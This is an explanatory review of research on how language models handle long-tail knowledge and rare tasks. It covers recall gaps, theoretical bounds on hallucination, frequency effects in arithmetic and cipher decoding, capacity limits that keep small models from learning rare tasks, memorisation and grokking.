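| Measure | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 pp |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 pp |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 pp |

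Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model had encoded and could directly recall about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the 60% would rise only to 63%, so most of the difference comes from recall.

When models built to think before answering did so, they recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall without thinking, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The questions need no chain of reasoning, so the intermediate text probably helps the model retrieve a stored answer. Thinking also helped with questions that reverse the order of the original text. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. Thinking cut this gap to 2 percentage points. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than those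 in the original order for nearly all the models, so a model can often recognise an answer that it fails to produce.

In their earlier work on long-tail knowledge, Kandpal and colleagues had models answer without thinking or a priming passage, so they could not distinguish facts a model lacked from facts it had stored but could not recall. Their explanation may still be right for the models of that time, because small models in the newer study had much larger encoding gaps between popular and rare facts. For the strongest models, missing knowledge causes only a small share of errors on facts of this kind.

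The recall test is stricter than the encoding test, which exaggerates the contrast. A model needs to pass only one of two encoding tasks but all four recall questions. Suppose it passes each task or question independently, with a probability of 95% for popular facts and 90% for rare ones. It would then appear to encode 99.8% of popular facts and 99% of rare ones, but recall only 81% and 66%, even though the tasks and questions were equally hard. Real answers to similar questions are far from independent, so the true distortion is smaller. The difference in strictness also doesn't easily explain the results for thinking, since recovery depended strongly on whether a fact was encoded. Still, the size of the recall gap is less certain than the table suggests.

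Page views are also a limited measure because they count readers rather than training documents. An obscure detail on a famous person's page counts as popular, although it may appear in only a few documents. Even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page is likely to be in every large training set, perhaps in several copies. The study therefore provides little evidence about facts that appear once in a local newspaper or a council's minutes, and it does not show how many exposures a fact needs before a model can encode or recall it.

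Much long-tail knowledge is poorly covered by Wikipedia. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys failures in languages with little online text, regional histories, and specialist fields such as local law. In one medical study it cites, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's signs and symptoms. Some of these failures involve reasoning as well as recall, but they are a reason not to assume that models have encoded 95% of such material.

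### Facts that appear only once

A model cannot encode or recall a fact that is absent from its training data, but it may still generate a plausible but false statement about it, known as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that under certain conditions a model must hallucinate at a rate of about the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

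The proof starts from an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set contains ten reports of what somebody had for lunch. Three describe the same lunch, two describe another, and the other five each describe a different one. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of lunches that appear only once (five) by the number of reports (ten), not by the number of different lunches (seven). The result is that about half of all future reports will describe lunches absent from the training set.

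A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match real frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model of lunch reports must therefore give about half of its probability to lunches that are not in its training data. Nearly all of that probability will go to false reports, because far more lunches are imaginable than ever took place, and nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones from the false ones.

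With a probability of at least 99%, the simplest version of the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n

where M is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, the number of training statements. C measures how far the model is from calibration, F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. The last term makes the bound useless for ten reports. For a million reports with M = 0.5, a perfectly calibrated model and 100,000 falsehoods for every fact, it gives 0.5 − 0 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.49. If C were 0.2, the guaranteed rate would fall to 0.29.

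The bound uses the facts that appear once in the training data only to estimate how many facts are missing from it. It does not imply that models get the facts they have seen once wrong, and it would still hold if a model correctly recited every one of them.

Kalai and Vempala also show that, in general, their lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be raised much. They describe a simple model that draws a fact from its training data with probability 1 − M and an unseen statement at random with probability M. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most M.

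The bound rests on strict assumptions: every training document is an independent sample, contains at most one fact, and is true, and the model generates text without a prompt. Most importantly, the facts are arbitrary, so that after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Arithmetic does not fit this description, because a model can learn the rule that makes a sum correct. The habits of somebody who eats the same lunch every day do not fit it either, because a model can predict one day's lunch from another's. The bound also does not explain errors about facts that appear several times. Real articles and books are usually mentioned many times, so invented references probably have another cause, such as limited capacity or failures of recall.

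### Whether a model can escape the bound

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem behind this example subtracts an allowance for chance, which shrinks slowly as the training data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model with 364 possible wrong dates per person, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% after a million training examples, and at least about 18% after 100 million.

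Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for these base models. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated model of language. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, while post-training can move them away from it. They say hallucinations persist partly because of how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model gets a higher score by guessing.

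Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. They replace calibration with a simpler property, innovation, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If true statements are rare and unseen ones are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates at all will hallucinate with high probability. One of Kalai and Vempala's weaker bounds loosens as the corpus grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's result does not depend on corpus size. More data could still help indirectly, by leaving fewer facts unseen, but a model that continues to produce unseen arbitrary statements will get most of them wrong. To avoid these errors, it has to repeat what it has seen, abstain or look the answer up.

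Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first used facts about films to train very simple models that predict each item from the one before. As the share of facts that appeared once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50%. This is compatible with the bound because the models also became less calibrated.

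Miao and Kearns then finetuned small transformer models on 10,000 synthetic biographies and deliberately made them overconfident by repeating some of the examples. In T5-small, the smallest model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, while it kept improving in a model trained without the repeats. In two versions of GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. They warn that a model may also bring up the repeated facts too often. The method has yet to work in a large model, where heavy repetition of a small part of the data can damage other skills.

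## Accuracy on arithmetic, ciphers and other exact tasks by frequency

Unlike arbitrary facts such as birthdays, multiplication and simple ciphers follow rules that apply equally to common and rare numbers or words. A model that is much more accurate on the common ones may not be relying on the rules alone. Researchers found large accuracy gaps between common and rare cases in models from before 2025. The gaps are much smaller in models trained to reason, but nobody seems to have fully tested the newest models.

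### Common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) compared three open models' accuracy on arithmetic with how often the numbers appeared in their training data. The models were trained on the Pile, a public corpus, so the researchers could count every whole number of up to six digits in it. They also counted how often numbers and units of time appeared within five words of each other.

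They then set 11 tasks. Two were addition and multiplication, with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. Two more replaced the plus or times sign with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from worked examples in the prompt. The other seven were conversions between units of time. For each first number, such as 23, they averaged the model's accuracy over the questions that used it. The performance gap is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth. The table gives results for GPT-J, the largest of the models, with 6 billion parameters, when the prompt contained eight worked examples.

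| Task | Overall accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 pp |
| Multiplication, with the sign hidden | 9.4% | 31.3 pp |
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 pp |
| Minutes to seconds | 49.9% | 72.1 pp |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 pp |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 pp |

A gap of 74.6 percentage points means GPT-J got at least 74.6% of the multiplications right for the most common numbers and at most 25.4% for the least common. Even the "rare" numbers appear millions of times in the Pile. The gaps for unit conversions are less reliable because each of those tasks had 100 questions or fewer, so a tenth of a task's questions is only about ten.

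The size of a gap also depends on overall accuracy. With no worked examples, GPT-J converted only 1% of years to months correctly, and the gap was zero because it failed on common and rare numbers alike. The gap for decades to years is also zero, but because the model converted nearly all numbers correctly, since the task only requires appending a zero.

These results do not show that frequency caused the differences, and Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. The two-digit numbers that people write most often include many small or round ones, and 20 × 18 is easier to calculate than 23 × 18. Averaging over the second number does not correct for this. The gap in multiplication grew to 86.0 percentage points when the researchers ranked questions by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer. One would expect this if the model recalled products from its training text,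 but small products are also both common and easy to calculate.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to separate frequency from difficulty by comparing common and rare versions of tasks that take similar work. They made three predictions about models trained to predict text:

- **Task frequency:** models do better on common tasks than on rare tasks of equal complexity.
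- **Output probability:** models do better when the correct answer is likely text, such as an ordinary sentence, than when it is unlikely text, such as shuffled words.
- **Input probability:** models sometimes do better when the question contains likely text, but this effect is weaker.

"Embers of Autoregression" uses the shift cipher as its main example. This cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". In C4, a corpus of web text, the most common shift is 13, which people use online to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. A shift of 1 is also common because it is the simplest illustration, as is a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it. A shift of 13 appears about 60 times as often as a shift of 2.

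GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, decoded 82% of sentences encoded with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored below 3% on every other shift except 13, although the prompt always named the shift and gave an example. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five pairs of tasks. Boar Etruscan is the researchers' own variant of Pig Latin, which adds "-uv" to words instead of "-ay".

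| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a linear function | (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
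| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | Boar Etruscan | 13% |

The test of output probability kept the task fixed and varied how likely the correct answer was. The likely answers were news sentences. Replacing some of their words produced less likely sentences, and shuffling those produced very unlikely ones. GPT-4's accuracy on the cipher with a shift of 13 fell from 51% on the news sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. Its accuracy at restoring sentences whose word order had been reversed fell from 97% to 53%. The effect was small for acronyms, where it scored 76% on common words and 67% on rare ones.

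Input probability mattered less, as predicted. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences and 11% of very unlikely ones. On most other tasks the effect was small or absent. The exception was birthdays, where accuracy fell from 99% for the most-mentioned public figures to 23% for the least-mentioned.

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) added three models from other developers. Claude 3 decoded some rare shift ciphers well, which suggests it used a more general method, but its accuracy was still highest for a shift of 13.

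### How a likely answer can displace the correct one

McCoy and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule, which says how to combine evidence with expectations. For a model that has to find the most probable output for a given input, the rule gives

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term, the prior, is the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the input. The term before it, the likelihood, is the probability of the input given the output. In a cipher with a known shift, only one sentence can produce a given coded message. A perfect decoder would give every other sentence a likelihood of zero, so the prior would make no difference.

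A neural network rarely gives a wrong answer a probability of exactly zero. Once several sentences have some likelihood, the prior affects which one comes out ahead. In an invented example, a model's noisy decoding favours the correct sentence over a wrong one by 0.9 to 0.1, but the wrong sentence is 20 times likelier as a piece of English. The probability of the correct sentence is then

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.9 / 2.9 ≈ 31%

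A model that always picks the most probable sentence would get this one wrong, even though its decoding favoured the right answer. If the correct sentence is instead the one 20 times more likely, its probability rises to 18 / 18.1, or more than 99%.

Task frequency affects how well the model estimates the likelihood. A model trained on few examples of a task will have a noisier estimate of how inputs and outputs correspond, so it will depend more on the prior. The next table extends the invented example to a task the model has trained on heavily and one it cannot do at all.

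| Decoding evidence, correct to wrong | Correct sentence 20 times likelier | Wrong sentence 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 to 0.001 (common task) | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.9 to 0.1 (rarer task) | 99.4% | 31% |
| 0.5 to 0.5 (no idea of the task) | 95% | 5% |

The frequency of a task in training data has little effect on accuracy when the correct answer is likely text, but it matters greatly when the answer is unlikely text. A test that uses only ordinary sentences may therefore miss this effect.

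Input probability has a weaker effect because models can usually apply what they have learned to new inputs. Input probability should matter most when a model has to learn the answer for each input separately, as with people's birthdays.

The account also predicts which mistakes a model will make. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of their news sentences to a similar but unlikely one, encoded the result with a shift of 13 and asked the models to decode it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the original, more likely sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 wrote that names were "changed" for security reasons when the message said "chanted". With rare shifts, which the model could barely decode, its output was sometimes unrelated to the message. It decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

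McCoy and colleagues' formula describes the problem a model has to solve. They do not claim that the model calculates a prior and a likelihood separately, and a system could behave this way without representing either one. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, add the same caveat to their own Bayesian analysis, which looks for preferences among the shifts. They gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model clearly preferred some over others. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 strongly favoured one shift, which the researchers suggest may reflect Caesar's shift of 3. Both Gemma models leaned towards low shifts, although the most common shift in web text is 13, so these preferences do not simply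 match how often each shift appears there.

### Whether common tasks are just easier

Some of the pairs in *Embers of Autoregression* are open to the same objection as the arithmetic results. Picking out the second letter of a word may be harder than picking out the first, even for a model that can spell. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, but the acronym task requires it to find the right letter in seven words without writing out their spelling. The Boar Etruscan comparison instead mixes task frequency with output probability, because the unfamiliar endings make the correct output less likely as text.

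Other comparisons control for difficulty much better. A cipher with a shift of 2 should be about as hard as one with a shift of 1 or 3, yet GPT-4 almost always failed on it and usually succeeded on the other two. In a second test of linear functions, both functions had the same correct answers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the temperature conversion and 0% on the rare function, so the difference did not come from one function having more likely answers.

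GPT-4 was much more accurate at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which appears in C4 about 150 times less often. Sorting numbers helps test whether the reversed direction alone makes the task harder. GPT-4 was almost equally accurate in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), and these differ much less in frequency, with descending order mentioned only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order.

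Two further tests separate the effect of output probability from that of task difficulty. Models count short lists better than long ones, so McCoy and colleagues picked list lengths that appear in text at least twice as often as the numbers just above and below them. Models counted these lists far more accurately than lists one or two items longer or shorter. The second test used a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which makes encoding and decoding the same operation because the alphabet has 26 letters. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when decoding into ordinary English and 21% when encoding ordinary English into cipher text.

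Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-4 seven-letter words encoded with each of the 25 shift ciphers and asked it to decode them one letter at a time, writing down each step. Its accuracy averaged 32%. On an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, it was almost perfect, so its errors with letters did not come from being unable to do the arithmetic.

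The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict whether each answer would be correct. Its inputs included the frequency of the shift in C4, the probability of the correct word, and the smallest number of places the language model had to move each letter, in either direction. All three had significant effects. Accuracy fell as the number of places grew, as expected from a real but error-prone procedure. But it jumped at a shift of 13, which requires the longest move. Varying the probability of the correct word moved accuracy between 26% and 70%.

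The jump in accuracy at a shift of 13 may not be entirely due to frequency. Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes moved letters in the wrong direction. This mistake does no harm with a shift of 13, because moving 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same letter. The model also seemed to have a second way of reaching the answer for this shift. For 55 of 100 common words, its written steps contained an error but its final answer was correct, compared with 34 of 100 for a shift of 4. For nonsense words, the figures were 19 and 1. Both a likely answer and a familiar cipher helped the model recover from its errors.

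Together, these comparisons make it very unlikely that difficulty explains the whole effect. However, they use public corpora as stand-ins for GPT-4's training data, and nobody varied what GPT-4 trained on.

### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained to generate intermediate text before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave a preview version some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Output probability still clearly affected accuracy, which rose on shift ciphers from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

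The effect of task frequency shrank much more. Accuracy was similar on the common and rare versions of all five tasks, including forming acronyms from second letters, where o1 scored 99.9% and GPT-4 had scored 3%. Scores this high could have hidden a remaining difference, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded likely sentences about equally well with letter shifts of 13 and 12, but did better with 13 on less likely sentences. This fits the Bayesian account, which predicts that task frequency matters most when the answer is unlikely.

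The amount of text o1 generates before answering is another measure of difficulty. OpenAI hid this text but reported its length in tokens. On all four tasks used to test output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely. It also used far more for a shift of 12 than for the more common shift of 13, and for second-letter acronyms than for the more common first-letter ones, even though accuracy was nearly the same. For the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts hardly differed.

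No study appears to have repeated the full set of tests on reasoning models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which used shift ciphers to evaluate a method of writing prompts. The test used 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. Given a short description of the task and asked to reason step by step, OpenAI's o3-mini got between 94% and 98% right, depending on its reasoning setting. At the highest setting it made ten errors in 625 attempts, so its accuracy on the 22 rare shifts was at least 98%, even if all ten errors were on those shifts.

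GPT-4's near-total failure on rare shifts in 2023 is therefore not a lasting limit of language models, although single words are easier than the sentences in the original test. Results still varied between models, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 80% with the same kind of prompt. Chen and colleagues used only the most likely words, so their results do not show whether output probability affects accuracy. Any effect of task frequency would also be hardest to detect on such words.

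In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on longer messages in nine ciphers. The models had to work out each cipher from three examples. DeepSeek-R1 decoded 73% of messages with a shift of 13, but only 8–24% in three ciphers that the researchers designed. Those ciphers also had more complicated rules, so the difference cannot be attributed to frequency. o1 decoded 79% of messages in Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, and 60% with a shift of 13, although a shift of 13 is probably more common online.

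A more informative test would give current models unlikely sentences encoded with common and rare cipher shifts, and record token counts as well as accuracy. It would also have to stop the models from running code, because a short program can decode any shift equally well.

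## Why rare tasks are learned late or not at all

A rare task adds little to the training loss, so one would expect a model to learn it slowly but still get there if training continued for long enough. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model may never get there, even if it could learn the same task on its own. Their argument starts from a standard formula for how the loss depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

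L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Extra data shrinks only the last term. With α at about 0.46, cutting the number of parameters to a tenth makes the middle term 2.9 times as large, however long the model trains. The formula gives only the total loss, so Huang and colleagues investigated which parts of the training data this remaining loss comes from.

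### Which features a small model keeps

They first studied a mixture of 32 simple prediction tasks. Each task depends on several features of the input, some of which contribute more to the answer than others. Before making a prediction, the model has to compress the input into N numbers, which all the tasks share. N is the model's width. Huang and colleagues prove that the total loss is lowest when the model keeps the N features with the highest utility:

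u = πλ

Here π is the task frequency and λ is the feature's contribution, the amount by which it reduces the error on its task.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the training examples and another 5%, and each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the first five features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, which ranks fifth overall. Its second has a utility of 0.0125, which ranks tenth. The table shows how much of each task's error remains at different widths.

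| Width | Common features kept | Rare features kept | Error left on common task | Error left on rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 13% | 39% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 7% | 24% |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 5% | 17% |

A model of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task, although a single feature would remove 61% of the error on it. The model instead learns a fourth feature of the common task, which removes only 4% of that task's error but applies to 19 times as many examples.

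The order in which models learn tasks depends on more than frequency. When the researchers gave the rarest tasks contributions that shrank more slowly, models learned some features of those tasks before the minor features of more common ones. Even in runs of a million steps, ten times the usual length, the error on tasks that did not fit stayed about the same as that of a model that always predicts the average.

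The tasks in this experiment share no features, so they compete as strongly as possible. Real tasks overlap, and a model that has learned to add in English has probably learned most of what it needs to add in Welsh. The rule should therefore apply mainly to the parts of a rare task that it does not share with common ones.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The utility rule describes where training ends up. To show how it gets there, Huang and colleagues analyse a model with a single unit and two tasks. The unit is at an angle θ from the setting that suits the common task. An example of the rare task increases θ, and each example of the common task reduces it again. For small angles, the share of θ that remains after G common examples is

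(1 − 2η)^G ≈ e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of each training step. With η = 0.01, 67% of the change is left after 20 common examples and 13% after 100. If the next rare example comes only then, the model has to start almost from scratch. When the researchers simulated a model with two units, one specialised in each task and the problem disappeared.

Overwriting is also less of a problem in larger models, because a task changes the parameters only to the extent that the model still gets it wrong. Once a wide model has fitted the common tasks, their updates become too weak to overwrite the rare task's features. In the example above, a model of width 4 that learned the rare feature would lose it again to the common task's fourth feature, which has a higher utility (0.059 against 0.05). A model of width 5 has room for both, and it keeps the rare feature because the common task's fifth feature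 has a utility of only 0.038.

To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then put enough examples of it into one batch to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned a little from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide models kept much of what they had learned and built on it.

### New tasks in real pretraining

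The same researchers then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. They inserted examples of two tasks that were very unlikely to occur naturally in this text. Each task uses 100 random words with hidden values from 0 to 99, and each example consists of two of these words followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is "pony" if the first word has the lower value and "provisional" otherwise. In the modular addition task, the answer is the word whose value is the sum of the other two words' values, with 100 subtracted if the sum is 100 or more. The values never appear in the text, so a model has to infer them from the examples.

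Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers used half for training and half for testing. They varied the rate at which each task appeared from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. A full run has about 50,000 batches, so at the lowest rate each training pair appeared about once.

Models learned tasks in order of frequency, and larger models learned the inserted tasks at frequencies too low for smaller models to learn them. Accuracy on the test pairs rose along with recall of the training pairs, whereas a model that had only stored the training pairs would have had to guess on the test pairs. The test pairs are still close to the training data, since they combine the same 100 words in the same format.

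The models' internal representations provide further evidence that they learned a rule. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the researchers found a single direction along which the words were ordered by their hidden values. When they replaced one word's position along it with another's, the answer changed as the rule predicts in 96% of cases.

Small models might only learn more slowly, so Huang and colleagues also compared models at the point where they predicted ordinary text equally well. When the comparison task appeared between 10 and 100 times per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on it. When it appeared once per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued. At that frequency, model size seems to limit how well a model can learn the task as well as how quickly, at least within the length of these runs.

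The next experiment kept the overall frequency of the task equal and varied the gaps between examples. Some models received one comparison example in every batch, others 10 every ten batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones left the model with a higher loss on the task. Forgetting between examples could explain this, but so could the number of updates, since putting 100 examples into one batch gives the model one update on the task instead of 100. This experiment alone cannot separate the two effects, but larger models retained more from examples grouped in the same way, which suggests that forgetting plays some part.

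Finally, the researchers measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the gradient from the comparison task in the neurons most involved in that task. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the cosine similarity averaged almost zero, so training on ordinary text had almost no effect on the task. In the model with 20 million parameters, it averaged 0.10 and varied widely. The researchers call this interference, but a positive similarity means that a step on ordinary text would, on average, slightly improve the task. This shows that training on ordinary text affects the task in the small model, but not that it erases what the model has learned about the task.

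### Small models with very long training

Huang and colleagues did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters. They list another gap, overtrained models, which are trained on far more data than is usual for their size. This second gap matters in practice because developers often overtrain small models to get models that are cheap to run.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, the models could state almost none of the details. Above 30%, accuracy began to climb. They then extended a run with 20% biographies to 512 billion tokens, and accuracy was still near zero even though each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. They found similar thresholds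 in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and for the task of calculating the slope of a line through two points.

Their explanation closely resembles the utility rule. A model with limited capacity does best to use it for whatever lowers the total loss most, and below a certain frequency, memorising a biography lowers the loss less than other uses of the same capacity. They predicted and confirmed that deleting some of the biographies at random can increase the number the model memorises, because each remaining one then appears more often.

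In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) find that a lack of spare capacity also makes models forget. They pretrained models with 6 million parameters and then trained them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. Without the penalty, even models with spare capacity forgot a good deal. Regular reminders of old material therefore reduce forgetting, as does making the model larger. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that making a task more frequent may be a cheaper way to teach it than training a larger model.

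### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had already proposed that models learn in order of frequency. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that the kth most used skill is useful on a share of examples proportional to

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n skills then has an avoidable loss proportional to n^−α. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, the amount of data needed to reach the nth skill is proportional to 1/pₙ, or n^(α+1). Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that value, learning ten times as many skills takes about 12 times as much data and lowers the avoidable loss by only 17%.

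"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports an experiment on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some far more frequent than others. In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones add up to an odd or an even number. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, the most common first. They learned each one fairly suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

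The evidence from real language models is much weaker. For most tokens, the Pythia models' predictions improved gradually with size. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because predicting most tokens depends on several skills, but improvement would also be gradual if separate skills did not exist. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

The two accounts differ on whether more data is enough for a model to learn a rare skill. In Michaud and colleagues' model, a network with enough capacity learns a skill once it has trained on enough examples of it, whenever they appear. Huang and colleagues add that the examples must come close enough together for the model to retain something from one to the next.

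Other researchers dispute how closely learning time follows frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the two are inversely proportional only under plain gradient descent. This fits the finding by Kunstner and colleagues that Adam removes much of the disadvantage of rare words. Skills may also depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so a model can learn a common task late because the task needs a rare skill.

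### Why memorising rare examples can improve accuracy

Memorisation may be a step towards learning a rare task if a model has to retain something from each rare example until the next one arrives. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a different reason why memorising rare examples can be useful for classifiers, which assign labels to inputs such as photographs.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, seen close up, in flight or half hidden by leaves. When the frequencies of the subpopulations have a long tail, many of them appear exactly once in the training set. Some of these single examples are outliers that will never matter again. Others belong to subpopulations that make up about one in n of all photographs, where n is the size of the training set, and these are likely to turn up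 in later use. A learner cannot tell from one example which kind it is. If it ignores all single examples, it will misclassify later photographs from the useful subpopulations. To avoid this, it must memorise all their labels, including those of the outliers and some that are wrong.

Not memorising rare examples can raise a model's error rate substantially. Feldman considers 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error rate, where n is the number of training examples. With ten equally common classes, a model that guessed on these examples would get nine in ten of them wrong, which adds 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. The best possible error rate in this setting is about 15%, so not memorising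 these examples raises it by almost half.

Feldman also points to classifiers trained with strict privacy guarantees, which prevent them from memorising individual labels. On photographs of house numbers, one such model reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% without the guarantees. Privacy methods also add noise to training, so the lack of memorisation may not account for the whole difference.

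Like Kalai and Vempala's bound, the theory suits arbitrary facts better than arithmetic, because it assumes that the label of a single example cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, but according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is still unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to inputs that combine several rare elements, where memorising each element separately can help a model handle the combination.

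In Feldman's theory, memorising an example helps only with other examples from the same subpopulation. Huang and colleagues go further and suggest that traces of many rare examples can add up to a general rule. Their experiments are consistent with this, but did not show that a model prevented from memorising the training pairs would fail to learn the rule.

### Grokking: a late switch from memorised items to a rule

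Sometimes a model fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found an extreme case. They trained small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, on tables of operations such as division modulo 97, in which the answer is always a whole number from 0 to 96. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the model could not use its digits. One model trained on half of a table memorised nearly all of that half in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after about a million.

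The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. For one operation on permutations, the model needed about 25–30% of the table to generalise in reasonable time. Within that range, removing another 1% of the table increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing 5% would make the median time five to eight times as long. With much larger shares, accuracy on new items rose almost as soon as accuracy on the training items. For one irregular formula, the models only memorised the training items, even with 95% of the table.

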